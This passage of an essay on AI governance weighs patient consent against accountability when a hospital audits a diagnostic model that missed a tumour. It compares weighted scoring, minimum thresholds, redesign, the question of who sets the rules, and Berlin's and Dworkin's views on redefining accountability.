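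Weighing balances the goals by scoring each option on each goal, multiplying each score by that goal's weight and adding up the results. The numbers below come from an example in slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, with consent and accountability in place of the original privacy and explainability.

| What the auditor may read | Consent (weight 3) | Accountability (weight 2) | Total |
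|---|---|---|---|
| Files of patients who agree | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| A sample of files without names | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| The whole log | 2 | 5 | 16 |

The hospital would read only the files of patients who agree. But consent has 60% of the total weight, and if its share fell below about 57%, reading the whole log would score highest. With the current scores, another option always scores higher than the sample, whatever the weights. The sample would score highest, with 18 points, if the hospital decided that it was nearly as informative as the whole log and raised its accountability score to 4.5. Sanderson and colleagues warn that such scores and weights can be subjective when a goal is hard to measure.

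With minimum thresholds, an option has to be good enough on every goal. If the hospital required at least 3 for both consent and accountability, only the sample would pass, although weighing could never select it. Thresholds prevent the hospital from making up for a very poor audit with excellent protection of consent, or the reverse. But if it required 4 for both, nothing would pass, and if it lowered the threshold for consent to 2, it would still have to choose between the sample and the whole log. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) therefore proposes first excluding any use of AI that violates minimum rights and then comparing the remaining options. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn has not tested it.

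The hospital can also try to redesign the system so that it doesn't have to choose between goals. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes two ways to do this, one of which is to specify a value differently. Privacy, for instance, may mean that information stays secret, that people control who gets it, or that it reaches only people for whom it is appropriate. If privacy means secrecy, the hospital should store as little as possible in the log. If it means appropriate sharing, a medical auditor bound to confidentiality may read a file that an employer may not.

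The hospital could also ask for consent before the scan. The patient's answer then cannot depend on whether the model got it wrong, and she can say what should happen to her record if she dies. This would make the audit less likely to miss the worst errors.

Van de Poel's other way is innovation. The hospital could use cryptographic methods to let the auditor calculate error rates without seeing anyone's record. The widow could learn from these rates whether the model often misses tumours like her husband's. But if a patient's disease is so rare that any description of the error would identify her, no technique will let the hospital explain the error publicly and keep her anonymous.

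Redesign can also come too late. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* observes that moral conflicts often result from earlier bad decisions, and the hospital could have avoided much of this conflict by asking patients when it set up the log. It should still redesign the log for future scans. For the records it already holds, it is safest to apply thresholds first and then weigh only the options that pass.

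Whatever it decides, the hospital has to justify what it gives up. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions from medical ethics for overriding a principle. To open a file against a patient's wishes, the hospital would need:

- a stronger reason for the audit than for respecting her refusal;
- a realistic chance that reading the file will help;
- no morally better alternative;
- a limit on access to what the audit requires;
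- measures to minimise any harm to her;
- impartial treatment of everyone affected.

These conditions would rule out opening the whole log if a sample were enough to answer the widow's question. But Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers must judge for themselves how to apply the conditions, so different developers may choose differently in the same case.

### Who decides which goal comes first

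Someone has to set the ranking, weights or thresholds, and the choice of who does so already favours one of the goals. If patients vote on the rules for the log, participation comes first. If a health regulator sets them, the hospital has adopted the delegation model, because the regulator acts for the government that gave it its powers. If each patient decides about her own file, consent comes first. Asking who should choose between these procedures doesn't help, because the options are the same three. Patients could vote on whether to hold a vote, but someone would first have to decide to settle that question by voting.

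Constitutions raise the same problem, because a people can adopt one democratically only by following a procedure that also needs democratic approval. Olson (2007), in *Paradoxes of Constitutional Democracy*, describes this as an infinite regress of "procedures presupposing procedures".

The regress shows that the hospital has no neutral starting point, but some starting points are better than others. If the company that sold the model could decide whether anyone may examine the model's errors, defenders of all three procedures would have reason to object. *The Logic of Legitimacy* traces the regress to the assumption that an arrangement must pass a fixed threshold of legitimacy. The article broadly supports an alternative from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which legitimacy develops over time. The hospital could then begin with an imperfect procedure and improve it. For example,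 the regulator could set temporary rules, patients could vote on them within a year, and anyone affected could challenge them in the meantime.

Olson objects that nobody can judge a changing constitution's legitimacy by predicting how it will turn out. The hospital therefore cannot justify opening a file today by predicting that patients will approve next year. It needs reasons that are good enough now, and it should avoid steps that a later vote could not reverse. Temporary rules might allow a confidential inspection but not publication. Keeping the log closed until the vote is also risky, because the model could miss more tumours in the meantime.

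People may also agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. Van de Poel, following the philosopher John Rawls, calls this an overlapping consensus. A defender of consent might accept the nameless sample if patients could object to the use of their files, and a defender of participation might accept it if patients' representatives had helped design it. If a regulator would also choose the sample, it matters much less who decides.

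Where they would choose differently, there may be no single right answer. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* argues that designers can still choose rationally between options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. The hospital could reasonably choose either of two such options, but it would be arbitrary to give no reason for the choice, or to switch whenever an audit might embarrass it.

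### Berlin and Dworkin on redefining accountability

The hospital might try to avoid the choice by defining accountability to include participation, as the master-virtue view allows. Two philosophers who disagreed about whether values conflict would judge this definition differently.

Isaiah Berlin held that genuine values can clash without anyone having misunderstood them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he denied that any value always takes priority over another, but thought people could soften conflicts through compromise and should first try to avoid extreme suffering. He also disliked hiding a loss by renaming it. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he accepted that security and other goods can justify restricting freedom, but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same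 as freedom." He would probably say that if a hospital let patients vote but refused to answer a widow, the vote might be worth having but would not make the hospital more accountable to her.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that values support one another when people understand them properly. In his view, a law against murder takes away no liberty that anyone had a right to, so it involves no conflict between liberty and safety. To define accountability, he would ask why it matters. If it matters because powerful organisations should treat the people they affect as equals, a hospital that answers only to its directors has defective accountability, and giving patients a say might be part of the remedy. He would not accept a new definition just because it was convenient.

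Dworkin's method gives a good reason to criticise narrow forms of accountability, but it is less convincing about the patient whose file the auditor reads against her wishes. Even if the audit saves lives, the hospital seems to owe her an explanation and perhaps an apology, which would be hard to understand if she had lost nothing. A combined definition would also let the hospital cite the patients' vote when the widow asks why the model missed the tumour. Bovens's narrower definition avoids this. A follower of Dworkin can use it too, because values that support each other can still be checked separately. The hospital would then have to show both that the patients had a say and that the widow got an answer.
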